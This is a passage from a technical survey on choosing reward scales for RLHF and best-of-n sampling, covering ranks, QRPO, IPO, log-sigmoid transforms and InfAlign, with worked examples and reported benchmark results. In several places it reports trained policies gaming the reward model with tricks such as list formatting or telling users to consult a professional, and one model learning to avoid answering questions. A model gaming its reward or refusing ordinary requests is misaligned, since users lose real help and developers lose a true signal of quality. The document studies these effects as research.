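A language model can usually produce so many outputs that each has a tiny probability. If no two of them have the same reward, F≤ and F< almost coincide, and both are close to the output's reward rank F, the share of reference outputs to the same prompt that score lower. The difference between F≤ⁿ and F<ⁿ is then approximately n F^(n−1) times the output's reference probability. So best-of-n multiplies each reference probability by

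n F^(n−1) = n exp( (n − 1) ln F ).

The best-of-n policy is a tilted policy for the reward ln F, with 1/β = n − 1. *BOND* (2024), a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, uses this equivalence. For best-of-8, β is 1/7. An output that scores higher than all others becomes eight times as likely, and one at the median becomes a sixteenth as likely. Only outputs in about the top 26 percent gain probability.

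The earlier result that only positive affine transforms preserve the tilted policy still holds. Squaring r leaves ln F unchanged, so the reward in the exponent stays the same. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) gives this as the reason its training objective is invariant to increasing transforms.

Tilting by the raw reward gives best-of-n only if the raw reward is already a positive affine transform of ln F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this requires a particular reward distribution. There must be a highest reward b, and the probability of a reward no higher than l must be

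exp( (l − b) / (β(n − 1)) ) for every l up to b.

Rewards with a normal distribution don't meet this condition, so best-of-n and the tilted policy differ for them.

More generally, a developer can replace the reward with any increasing function of its rank before applying a KL penalty. In the example, counting ties as half gives ranks of 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95 for A, B and C. Tilting by these ranks with β = 0.25 gives the policy (0.160, 0.483, 0.358), whether the rewards are (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 4) or (0, 1, 1.41).

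The tilted policy still depends on gaps, but the gaps now come from the reference policy. The rank gap between two neighboring outputs is half the sum of their reference probabilities, which is 0.45 between A and B and 0.20 between B and C. The gaps also depend on whether the developer chooses the rank, its logarithm or another function. *InfAlign* (2024), for example, looks for functions that suit the way users will sample from the trained model.

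### The policy with the highest win rate

An output's rank is its chance of beating a random output of the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that a policy's win rate is therefore the average rank of its outputs. Under π₀ this average is always 0.5. For best-of-4 in the example, it is 0.130 × 0.30 + 0.527 × 0.75 + 0.344 × 0.95, or about 0.76.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) argues that win rate is the natural objective when people supply only preferences, because such data determine the reward only up to an increasing transform and expected reward changes with the transform. The first premise is true of error-free comparisons, but choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model also determine the gaps between rewards, so a developer could then use either win rate or expected reward.

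Gui and colleagues then find the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. Win rate is an average of ranks, so this is the usual problem with the rank as the reward, and the solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(c F(y)) / Z, with c = 1/β.

Without ties, the ranks of reference outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This gives exact formulas:

1. Z is the average of exp(cu) for u between 0 and 1, which is (e^c − 1)/c.
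2. The win rate is the average of u exp(cu), divided by Z. This equals ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1)).
3. By the earlier identity for tilted policies, the KL divergence is c times the win rate minus ln Z:

KL = ((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (e^c − 1) − ln( (e^c − 1)/c ).

The same method works for best-of-n. Averaging u × n u^(n−1) gives a win rate of n/(n + 1). Counting gives the same value, because the reference policy's draw has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of n + 1 independent draws. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

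Setting c so that the two policies have the same divergence gives these win rates:

| n | KL from π₀ | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 88.9% | 89.0% |

The difference is largest at n = 2, where it is below one percentage point. For larger n, both policies put most of their probability on outputs with ranks near 1, where ln F is close to F − 1. Tilting by the logarithm of the rank therefore has almost the same effect as tilting by the rank itself.

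Drawing a random number of outputs can come even closer to the minimum divergence for a given win rate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes "best-of-Poisson", which draws one output plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and keeps the best. When ranks serve as the reward, its divergence exceeds the minimum by at most about 0.007, compared with 0.021 for best-of-2. The average number of draws can be any number above 1, so a developer can adjust it more finely than n.

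### What ties and repeated outputs change

The formulas for best-of-n assume that no output is drawn twice. Beirami and colleagues show that, in general, the formulas are only upper bounds. For best-of-4 in the example, they give a KL divergence of 0.636 and a win rate of 80 percent, but the exact values are 0.522 and 76 percent. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the exact divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, although the formula grows without limit as n increases.

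The error is small when every output is rare. If no output has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win-rate formula by at most (n − 1)δ/2. With n = 8 and δ = 0.0001, these limits are about 0.011 and 0.0004. The error can be larger when a prompt has one very likely answer. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the KL formula was considerably too high even when n was about 20. Published comparisons that used this formula have therefore made best-of-n look somewhat less efficient than it is.

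Best-of-n remains close to optimal in the example despite the repeated outputs. At a divergence of 0.522, the policy with the highest win rate is (0.142, 0.482, 0.376). It wins 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for best-of-4.

However, the exact match with the reward ln F no longer holds. BOND's reward for best-of-n has an extra term for repeated outputs that depends on n. If A's reward is set to zero, the rewards that reproduce best-of-n are (0, 0.92, 1.15) for n = 2 and (0, 0.70, 0.92) for n = 4. The ratio of the upper gap to the lower gap differs between the two sets, so changing β can't turn one into the other.

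When outputs are either correct or incorrect, the treatment of ties makes a large difference. Suppose the reference policy is correct with probability p. If ties count as half, a correct output has rank 1 − p/2 and an incorrect one has rank (1 − p)/2. The gap is always 0.5, so using the rank has the same effect as using rewards of 1 and 0 with β doubled. If ties count in full, the ranks are 1 and 1 − p, and the gap is only p. When p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, tilting by rank multiplies the odds of a correct output by about 148 if ties count as half, but only by about 1.1 if they count in full.

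### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is expensive because the model has to write n outputs for every answer. Gui and colleagues instead train a model to produce the best-of-n distribution directly, using only the best and worst of n outputs to each prompt. Their method, BoNBoN, combines two objectives:

- The model learns to imitate the best outputs. With unlimited data this alone would give the best-of-n distribution, but in their experiments it improved the model only slightly.
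- The model learns how much more the best output should gain than the worst. Under best-of-n, the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one is, on average, (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) higher for the best output than for the worst. For n = 8 this is 18.15, whatever scale the rewards use.

A model trained only on the target for the difference can meet it by lowering the probability of both the best and the worst output, as long as it lowers the worst one's further. The probability then goes to other text, and in practice this made very long responses more common. Training the model to imitate the best outputs at the same time keeps their probability high.

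Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used the same public reward model to rank the training outputs and to decide which outputs won, so the experiment measures how well a method learns a given ranking, not whether people would agree with it. BoNBoN reached higher win rates than DPO and a related method, IPO, for the same change in average length. Some DPO and IPO models that matched its win rate wrote responses nearly twice as long as the starting model's. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length.

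### Ranks make the partition function exact

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) uses ranks for a different reason. The formula for the tilted policy requires Z, which developers can rarely calculate for raw rewards. DPO needs pairs of outputs to cancel it, but with ranks and no ties, Z is the same known number for every prompt:

Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

QRPO can therefore train on one output at a time. It reduces the squared difference between β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) and its target, F(y) − β ln Z. The log ratio is zero at the start of training, so an output gains probability only if its rank F(y) is above β ln Z. This threshold is about 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01.

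Estimating Z from raw rewards would be infeasible at such penalty weights. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, most of Z comes from outputs about ten standard deviations above the mean. A usable estimate would take around 10⁴⁰ samples, according to QRPO's analysis.

QRPO describes its best policy as approximately best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. That relation is exact for the logarithm of the rank. For the rank itself, n = 1/β − 1 matches the KL divergence more closely. At β = 0.1, QRPO's best policy has a divergence of 1.303, compared with 1.308 for best-of-9 and 1.489 for best-of-11. In preliminary experiments, training on the logarithm of the rank worked slightly worse than training on the rank.

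The main experiments compared four methods on two models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with two sets of chat prompts. All four used scores from the same reward model, ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO, a variant that adjusts for length, learned only which of two outputs had the higher score. REBEL learned the difference between the two scores, and QRPO learned the rank of a single output. The researchers trained 225 models with each method and selected the best ones on separate validation prompts. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, after a correction for length:

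| Starting model and training prompts | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

Before this training, the Llama model won about 18 percent of comparisons and the Mistral model about 27 percent. QRPO did best or tied for best in every row, although its lead over SimPO was small in most of them. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the Llama model's average pass rate from 20.9 percent to 32.7 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for DPO, 26.1 for REBEL and 22.3 for SimPO.

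These results show that training on ranks can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of the ranks. QRPO differs from REBEL both in using ranks and in learning from single outputs, and there was no raw-score version of QRPO to compare against, since that would require the unknown Z. Models trained with QRPO favored long answers less than those trained with DPO and SimPO, but so did models trained with REBEL, which uses raw score differences. That benefit therefore seems to come from using the reward model's scores instead of reducing them to wins and losses.

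### What ranks cost

An output's rank is estimated from a sample of reference outputs, so a small sample makes it imprecise. QRPO used between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt. With 20, the estimate for an output whose true rank is 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07. At β = 0.1, an error of that size roughly doubles or halves the output's target probability. More reference outputs improved QRPO's results when the training outputs came from the reference model. When the training outputs came from a stronger model, one to three reference outputs per prompt were nearly enough, because most training outputs scored higher than almost all of the reference model's.

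*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* notes that the logarithm of an estimated rank is a biased estimate of the true rank's logarithm, though the bias disappears as the sample grows. Underestimating the rank lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it, so the estimate is too low on average. If no sampled output scores below the one in question, the estimated rank is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

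Estimated ranks can also be misleading when many outputs tie. QRPO's published formula counts each tie in full. If every sampled reference program fails all its tests, a new program that also fails them all gets rank 1, above the threshold for gaining probability. Counting each tie as half would give the new program a rank of 0.5, which is below the threshold at β = 0.1.

A rank also depends on the reference policy. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their ranks would be 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. B's rank would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 even though the outputs and their rewards stayed the same. Once a model writes outputs with rewards that the reference policy almost never matches, nearly all of them have ranks close to 1, so ranks no longer distinguish good outputs from excellent ones. The QRPO paper suggests replacing the reference policy with the improved model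 and recalculating the ranks, which requires new samples.

Ranks discard the size of reward gaps, and this loss can be severe when a few outputs are worth far more than the rest. Raising C's reward from 2 to 1,000 leaves its rank at 0.95. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a flawed reward model gives the same top score to a small group of outputs, only some of which are valuable. If the group makes up 1 percent of reference outputs, both outputs in a random pair come from it once in 10,000 comparisons. The reward model therefore makes almost no ranking errors, yet any method that relies on it may choose the worthless members of the group and lose an arbitrarily large amount of true reward. The loss would barely change a win rate, because the ranks inside the group span only 0.01.

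Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong objective when rewards have an absolute scale, since a small win and a large win should then count differently. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) makes a similar distinction when choosing how many outputs to draw, which it does by weighing the expected improvement against the waiting time. For rewards learned from preferences, it uses ranks, because subtracting seconds from a raw score has no clear meaning and because, with ranks, the same exchange rate between quality and time can be used for every task. Accuracy on math or programming problems is already comparable across prompts, so the raw reward is the right choice there for a developer who wants the highest average accuracy.

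Finally, ranks remove information about which prompts matter. Without ties, the KL divergence of the win-rate-optimal policy depends only on c, so it is the same for every prompt. Suppose the outputs to one prompt differ only in punctuation, and the example's rewards shrink to (0, 0.01, 0.02). Under the raw rewards with β = 1, the tilted policy's divergence falls from 0.30 to about 0.00002. Under ranks with β = 0.25, it stays at 0.47, so the model moves as far from its starting point to fix punctuation as it would to fix a serious error.

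## On which scale should a learned reward be optimized?

Developers who optimize a learned reward under a KL penalty have to choose its scale. Most keep the log-odds from the Bradley–Terry fit. Researchers have also proposed using preference probabilities, log-odds that flatten above a reference level, or ranks transformed to suit how users will sample outputs.

### Any increasing function of preference probability

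Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote down an objective that covers many of these scales. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a person prefers y to y′, where y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed comparison distribution μ. For any increasing function Ψ, the objective is

average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) − β × KL(π‖π₀).

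The best policy is the tilted policy whose reward for y is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′.

Suppose Ψ is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of p(y ≻ y′) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as in standard RLHF and DPO.

Azar and colleagues object to the logit because it treats an increase in preference probability from 50 to 73 percent like one from 99 to 99.6 percent. Both add about 1 to the log-odds. If everyone prefers one output to another, the log-odds are infinite and the best policy never produces the second output, however large β is. Unanimous votes are common in small datasets. When 80 percent of people prefer an output, three annotators will all choose it 51 percent of the time, and a fit to those three votes alone would make the reward gap infinite.

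This problem is less severe in standard RLHF because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits the unanimous pairs, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to limit rewards in this way. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that the rewards implied by DPO tend to grow without limit in practice, sometimes while the probabilities of the preferred outputs fall toward zero.

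Azar and colleagues therefore propose the identity, Ψ(p) = p. The reward is then the average probability that people prefer an output to one drawn from μ, which lies between 0 and 1. Their method, IPO, trains directly on preference pairs by moving the difference in ln(π/π₀) between the preferred and rejected outputs toward 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so even a unanimous preference has a finite effect.

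With μ equal to π₀, the example's outputs A, B and C have average preference probabilities of 0.39, 0.62 and 0.80. Unlike ranks, these probabilities depend on the original reward gaps. They also depend on μ. The steps from A to B and from B to C are about 0.22 and 0.18, but they become 0.18 and 0.22 if μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Both log-odds steps are 1 under either μ. A developer who uses the identity therefore has to decide which outputs a good answer should be compared against.

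The paper's experiments have only two to four possible outputs and no language model. In one experiment, the data contain one comparison for each pair of three outputs, and one output wins both of its comparisons. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to π₀ as β increased. When an output had no wins in the data, DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of β.

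Another experiment uses four outputs whose preferences include a cycle. At β = 0.1, IPO favored the fourth output, which beats each of the others 75 percent of the time. DPO favored the first, which beats the second 99 percent of the time but usually loses to the other two. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99 percent preference. But if people compare all pairs equally often, the fourth output has the highest average log-odds (0.82, against 0.60 for the first) and also the highest Bradley–Terry reward. The logit alone therefore does not explain DPO's choice in that run.

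### Keeping log-odds to match people's choices

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) defends the log-odds scale for a different goal, which is to make a model's outputs vary as people's preferences do. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other, a model that maximizes reward without a penalty always gives the first.

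The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to choices from longer lists. It predicts that a person picks y from all the outputs with probability

exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)).

This is the best policy for an entropy bonus with β = 1. In the example it is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). C gets 73 percent of the probability that B and C share, which is the proportion of people who prefer C to B. Training on the squared rewards would give (0.017, 0.047, 0.936), and training on the square roots would give (0.128, 0.347, 0.525). Neither matches people's choices. Changing β also breaks the match. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer 98 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

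To show that the entropy bonus is the right regularizer, Xiao and colleagues look for a function R such that maximizing the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) gives the Plackett–Luce probabilities for any reward:

1. At the best policy, moving a little probability between outputs can't help, so r + R(π) + π R′(π) is the same for every output.
2. For the Plackett–Luce probabilities, r equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this gives ln π + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant.
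3. The last two terms on the left are the derivative of π R(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −ln π, plus terms that do not affect the best policy.

The average of −ln π is the entropy. The usual KL penalty instead multiplies each choice probability by π₀ before rescaling. At β = 1 it gives C a probability of only 0.343, even though the reward describes people's preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping training early does not remove this bias, because the policy that maximizes the training objective is biased.

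*Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a different assumption, that people's preferences directly reflect the output probabilities of some ideal language model. Under that assumption, standard RLHF does not recover the ideal model even with unlimited data and a tuned β, but adding an entropy term corrects this.

An entropy bonus over all possible text would also reward gibberish, so Xiao and colleagues restrict it to outputs that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the choice probabilities implied by its reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, and the measurement relies on the reward model's estimates of people's choices.

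A model that matches annotators' choices also reproduces their mistakes. If 12 percent of annotators pick the wrong answer to a factual question, the model gives the wrong answer 12 percent of the time. The proposal makes more sense for questions of taste, where a minority choice is not an error.

Near-duplicates cause another problem for the entropy bonus. If the example had two wordings of C, each with a reward of 2, the entropy-bonus policy would produce one or the other 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for C alone, although people presumably want C's content no more than before. Under the KL penalty, the two wordings would split C's reference probability of 0.1, and their combined probability would stay at 0.343.

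The preferences may also have log-odds that no set of reward differences can match. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and differences between annotators as violations of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three equally large groups rank the outputs ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

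### Flattening the reward above a reference output

Wang and colleagues derive a scale from the idea that training should make outputs "good". They call an output good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference output for the same prompt. (This is a single output, unlike the reference policy π₀.) The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose we draw outputs from π₀ and keep only good ones. By Bayes' rule, the kept outputs have probabilities proportional to π₀(y) × P(good | y). An exponent controls how strongly goodness counts, which gives the target π₀(y) × P(good | y)^(1/β).
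2. The tilted policy for a reward u equals this target if u(y) = ln P(good | y).
3. The Bradley–Terry model gives P(good | y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference output's reward. The transformed reward is therefore

u(y) = ln σ( r(y) − r_ref ).

The transformed reward rises almost as fast as r far below r_ref and is nearly flat far above it. At β = 1, for the two outputs that beat the reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time, the raw reward multiplies the second output's probability relative to the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues add that a reward model probably can't tell two such outputs apart reliably, so optimizing the raw reward would make large changes based on noise.

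In the example, taking B as the reference output gives A, B and C rewards of −1.31, −0.69 and −0.31. At β = 1 the best policy is (0.420, 0.390, 0.190), so C gains less probability and A keeps more than under the raw reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people chose between two replies in a conversation. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM-2. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 20,000 steps at a range of penalty weights. For harmlessness, the reference output was a variation on "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt.

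Two other models judged the results: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a prompted PaLM-2 model. Under both judges, the transformed reward had a higher win rate than the raw reward at every KL divergence. At similar divergences, it also led to fewer outputs with very low or very high scores. Models trained on the raw reward raised their scores by overusing tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The transform made these tricks less common.

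The ablation tested the two parts of the transform separately on helpfulness. Subtracting r_ref alone made no difference, and applying ln σ alone did worse than using the raw reward.

Both results arise because a Bradley–Terry fit leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. Subtracting r_ref changes only that constant, so the best policy stays the same. Without the subtraction, ln σ shrinks the differences between a prompt's rewards by an amount that depends on the constant. If the example's rewards are (5, 6, 7), the steps between them shrink from 1 to 0.004 and 0.002, and training barely changes the policy. If they are (−5, −4, −3), the steps become 0.99 and 0.97, so the transform has almost no effect.

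### Later tests of bounded rewards

Wang and colleagues experimented on models that are now old and small, and used other models instead of human judges. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared their transform with several others, using PPO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model. They propose σ(r − r_ref), without the logarithm, averaged over the reference outputs when there are several. This average is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the output to one from the starting model, so the proposal amounts to Azar and colleagues' identity scale with μ = π₀.

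The table shows results after one pass through the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2 and scored their answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions.

| Reward used for training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
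| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| ln σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid transform avoided the collapse seen with the raw reward, but its length-corrected win rate fell slightly below the starting model's. On held-out prompts, its reward kept rising while its win rate declined. The sigmoid did best on both benchmarks.

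These differences may have little to do with the shape of the transform. At any point in training, standardizing a reward and rescaling it by its minimum and maximum are both positive affine transforms, yet one was among the worst methods and the other came second. Dividing by the full range instead of the standard deviation makes the rewards several times smaller, which has the same effect as a larger β.

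The sigmoid also shrinks the gaps between rewards. In the example, with B as the reference output, it turns (0, 1, 2) into (0.27, 0.50, 0.73). The two gaps are still equal, so training on these values is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and multiplying β by about 4.3. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the raw reward's win rate. Since they compared the methods after equal amounts of training, not at equal KL divergence, we can't tell how much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from its curve.

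Another part of the advantage seems to come from stabilizing PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict future rewards. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable. In tests on four base models, the sigmoid beat the raw reward under PPO and another method with a critic. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. A transform can therefore help training reach a good policy even when it hardly changes which policy is best.

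In their tests, sigmoid-like functions gave higher win rates when applied to the centered reward, r − r_ref, than when applied to the raw reward, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' ablation.

### Transforming several rewards before adding them

Developers often train separate reward models for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add their scores. Applying an increasing transform to the scores before adding them can change even which single output is best, because the transform keeps the ranking on each property but can change the ranking of the sums.

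Wang and colleagues compare a balanced output, which beats its reference output 90 percent of the time on both properties, with a lopsided one that wins 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Their log-odds add up to the same total, about 4.39. If the lopsided output's 99 percent becomes 99.5, its total rises to 5.09 and it becomes the better output. The sum of the transformed rewards still favors the balanced output:

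ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 = ln 0.81, and ln 0.45 + ln 0.995 = ln 0.448.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If annotators' judgments of the two properties are independent for a given prompt and output, 0.81 is the probability that the balanced output is good in both respects. The sum of transformed rewards then measures how likely an output is to be both helpful and harmless, and a very high score on one property can't make up for a poor score on the other. The independence assumption can fail, for example when an annotator's dislike of an output's tone lowers both judgments.

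Wang and colleagues tested the sum of transformed rewards with both RLHF and best-of-n sampling. They counted an output as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both properties. With both methods, the sum of transformed rewards won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards.

The best-of-n result is especially useful because it involves no reinforcement learning. With a single reward, the transform could not have changed which output best-of-n picks, so the improvement must come from combining the rewards differently. In RLHF, the advantage at low KL divergence probably has the same cause. The gap was much larger at high divergence, where the policy trained on raw rewards had begun to exploit errors in them.

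*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar shape from economics, where each extra unit of a good usually adds less utility than the one before. It transforms only the harmlessness reward, doubling each score r below a threshold of 0 and replacing each score above 0 with ln(r + 1). A harmlessness score of 3 becomes 1.39, while a score of −3 becomes −6.

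A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on the sum of a transformed harmlessness reward and the unchanged helpfulness reward. A larger Gemma model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the two untransformed rewards. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75 percent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness. With each tie counted as half a win, its harmlessness win rate was 61 percent.

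Removing the logarithm above the threshold made only a small difference, so flattening high scores contributed little to the result. Removing the doubling below the threshold caused a severe drop in helpfulness, because the model began to avoid answering questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their tuned transform only with an unweighted sum, so simply increasing the weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain. Because of the arbitrary constant, a threshold of 0 can also mean something different on each prompt.

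### Fitting the scale to how users will sample

If a developer plans to use best-of-n sampling after training, the policy with the highest win rate for single outputs may not be the best one to train. *InfAlign* instead maximizes the win rate after best-of-n selection, with a penalty on the trained policy's KL divergence from π₀. For best-of-4, the win rate compares the best of four outputs from the trained policy with the best of four from π₀.

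The solution is a tilted policy for some transformed reward R. The policy and the reward have to satisfy two equations together:

1. π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).
2. R(y) is the rate at which the win rate after sampling rises when y gains a little probability, measured at π*.

Each equation depends on the other's solution. A developer could solve them in turn until the solutions are consistent, but doing this over all the possible outputs of a real language model would be infeasible.

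Ranks make the problem manageable. Without ties, their distribution under π₀ is always the same, so one calculation covers every prompt, model and reward. Let F(u) be the probability that an output of the trained policy has a rank of at most u. For best-of-n, the slope of the best transform at rank u is

n² F(u)^(n−1) u^(n−1).

An improvement at rank u matters only if the other n − 1 draws from the trained policy rank lower, which happens with probability F(u)^(n−1). It must also change whether the improved draw beats the reference policy's best draw, which is most likely at high ranks.

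When β is large, F(u) is close to u, and for n = 4 the slope is about 16u⁶. The transform is then proportional to u⁷, apart from a constant, and over half of its rise comes from the top tenth of ranks. *InfAlign* solved the equations numerically and found that e^(10u) works almost as well for best-of-4. About 63 percent of that function's rise comes from the top tenth. For single outputs, the best transform is the rank itself.

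In this table, β differs by row so that every policy in the example has a KL divergence of 0.297. The e^(10u) row shows the trained policy before best-of-4 sampling. The ratio in the second column is the step from B to C divided by the step from A to B.

| Scale | Ratio of steps | Best policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) |
| Average preference against π₀ | 0.82 | (0.267, 0.402, 0.330) |
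| ln σ(r − r_ref), with B as reference output | 0.61 | (0.253, 0.436, 0.311) |
| Rank u | 0.44 | (0.241, 0.471, 0.288) |
| e^(10u) | 6.46 | (0.372, 0.238, 0.390) |

The first four scales make B more common than under π₀, while e^(10u) makes it less common. If the model gets four attempts, it is worth risking more poor outputs for more chances at C.

The researchers trained PaLM-2 models with PPO and estimated ranks from 100 reference outputs per prompt. They evaluated the results with a larger PaLM-2 reward model, whose choices matched people's about 77 percent of the time, roughly as often as people agree with one another on these tasks. Compared with the best competing method, e^(10u) raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and up to 8 percent on summarization.

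An attacker may sample repeatedly and keep the most harmful output. The transform −e^(−10u), which changes fastest at the lowest ranks, improved the win rate under this worst-case sampling by up to 5 percent.

These are the largest gains reported, and they depend on knowing how the model will be sampled. The steep transform also magnifies errors in the estimated ranks. At a true rank of 0.90, an estimate from 100 outputs has a standard error of 0.03, and an error that large changes e^(10u) by about a third.

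*InfAlign* also trained on the plain rank, which it describes as having the same goal as IPO. Training on the rank still gave a better tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence than IPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods with the same target policy can therefore differ noticeably in practice, which makes it harder to attribute small gains to the choice of scale.

### Clipped rewards and average user utility

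All of these scales start from one reward per output, which doesn't show how much each user cares when users disagree. Suppose 60 percent of users get a utility of 0.1 from output A and 0 from B, and the other 40 percent get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. If users almost always choose the output they prefer, A wins about 60 percent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives A the higher reward. This puts the outputs in the wrong order, which no increasing transform can correct.

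Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by an alignment method's distortion. This is the highest average utility possible within a KL limit, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations of users. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). A higher κ makes choices more consistent. (The paper writes β for κ, which is unrelated to the penalty weight.)

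If each user gives only one comparison, every method provably has a distortion of at least about κ/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this level. It works with preference probabilities directly and looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats more than half the time. The distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially in κ.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution that supplies outputs for people to compare and the reference policy π₀ in the KL penalty. When users disagree, no single Bradley–Terry reward can match all their choices, so the fit depends on which outputs people compare most often. The fit can be poor for outputs that are rare in the comparisons but common under π₀.

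*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyzes clipped rewards, which replace any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. Clipping never reverses the order of two outputs, but it can create ties, so it is not strictly increasing. Let B be an upper bound on the log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for any output. Over a range of penalty strengths that the paper calls representative, the distortion grows in proportion to κB, apart from logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, it grows only in proportion to κ, the best possible rate. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences.

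The theorem gives worst-case growth rates but does not compare clipping with the sigmoid or log-sigmoid, so it does not show that clipping is the best transform. The choice of clipping limits also matters in practice. When Fu and colleagues clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean, the model won none of its length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons, while fixed upper limits reduced the damage from over-optimization. For a developer with diverse users, the theorem suggests starting with the data, because collecting comparisons on outputs from the reference policy removes the mismatch, whichever scale training then uses.

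## Is a reward model that ranks outputs correctly good enough for training?

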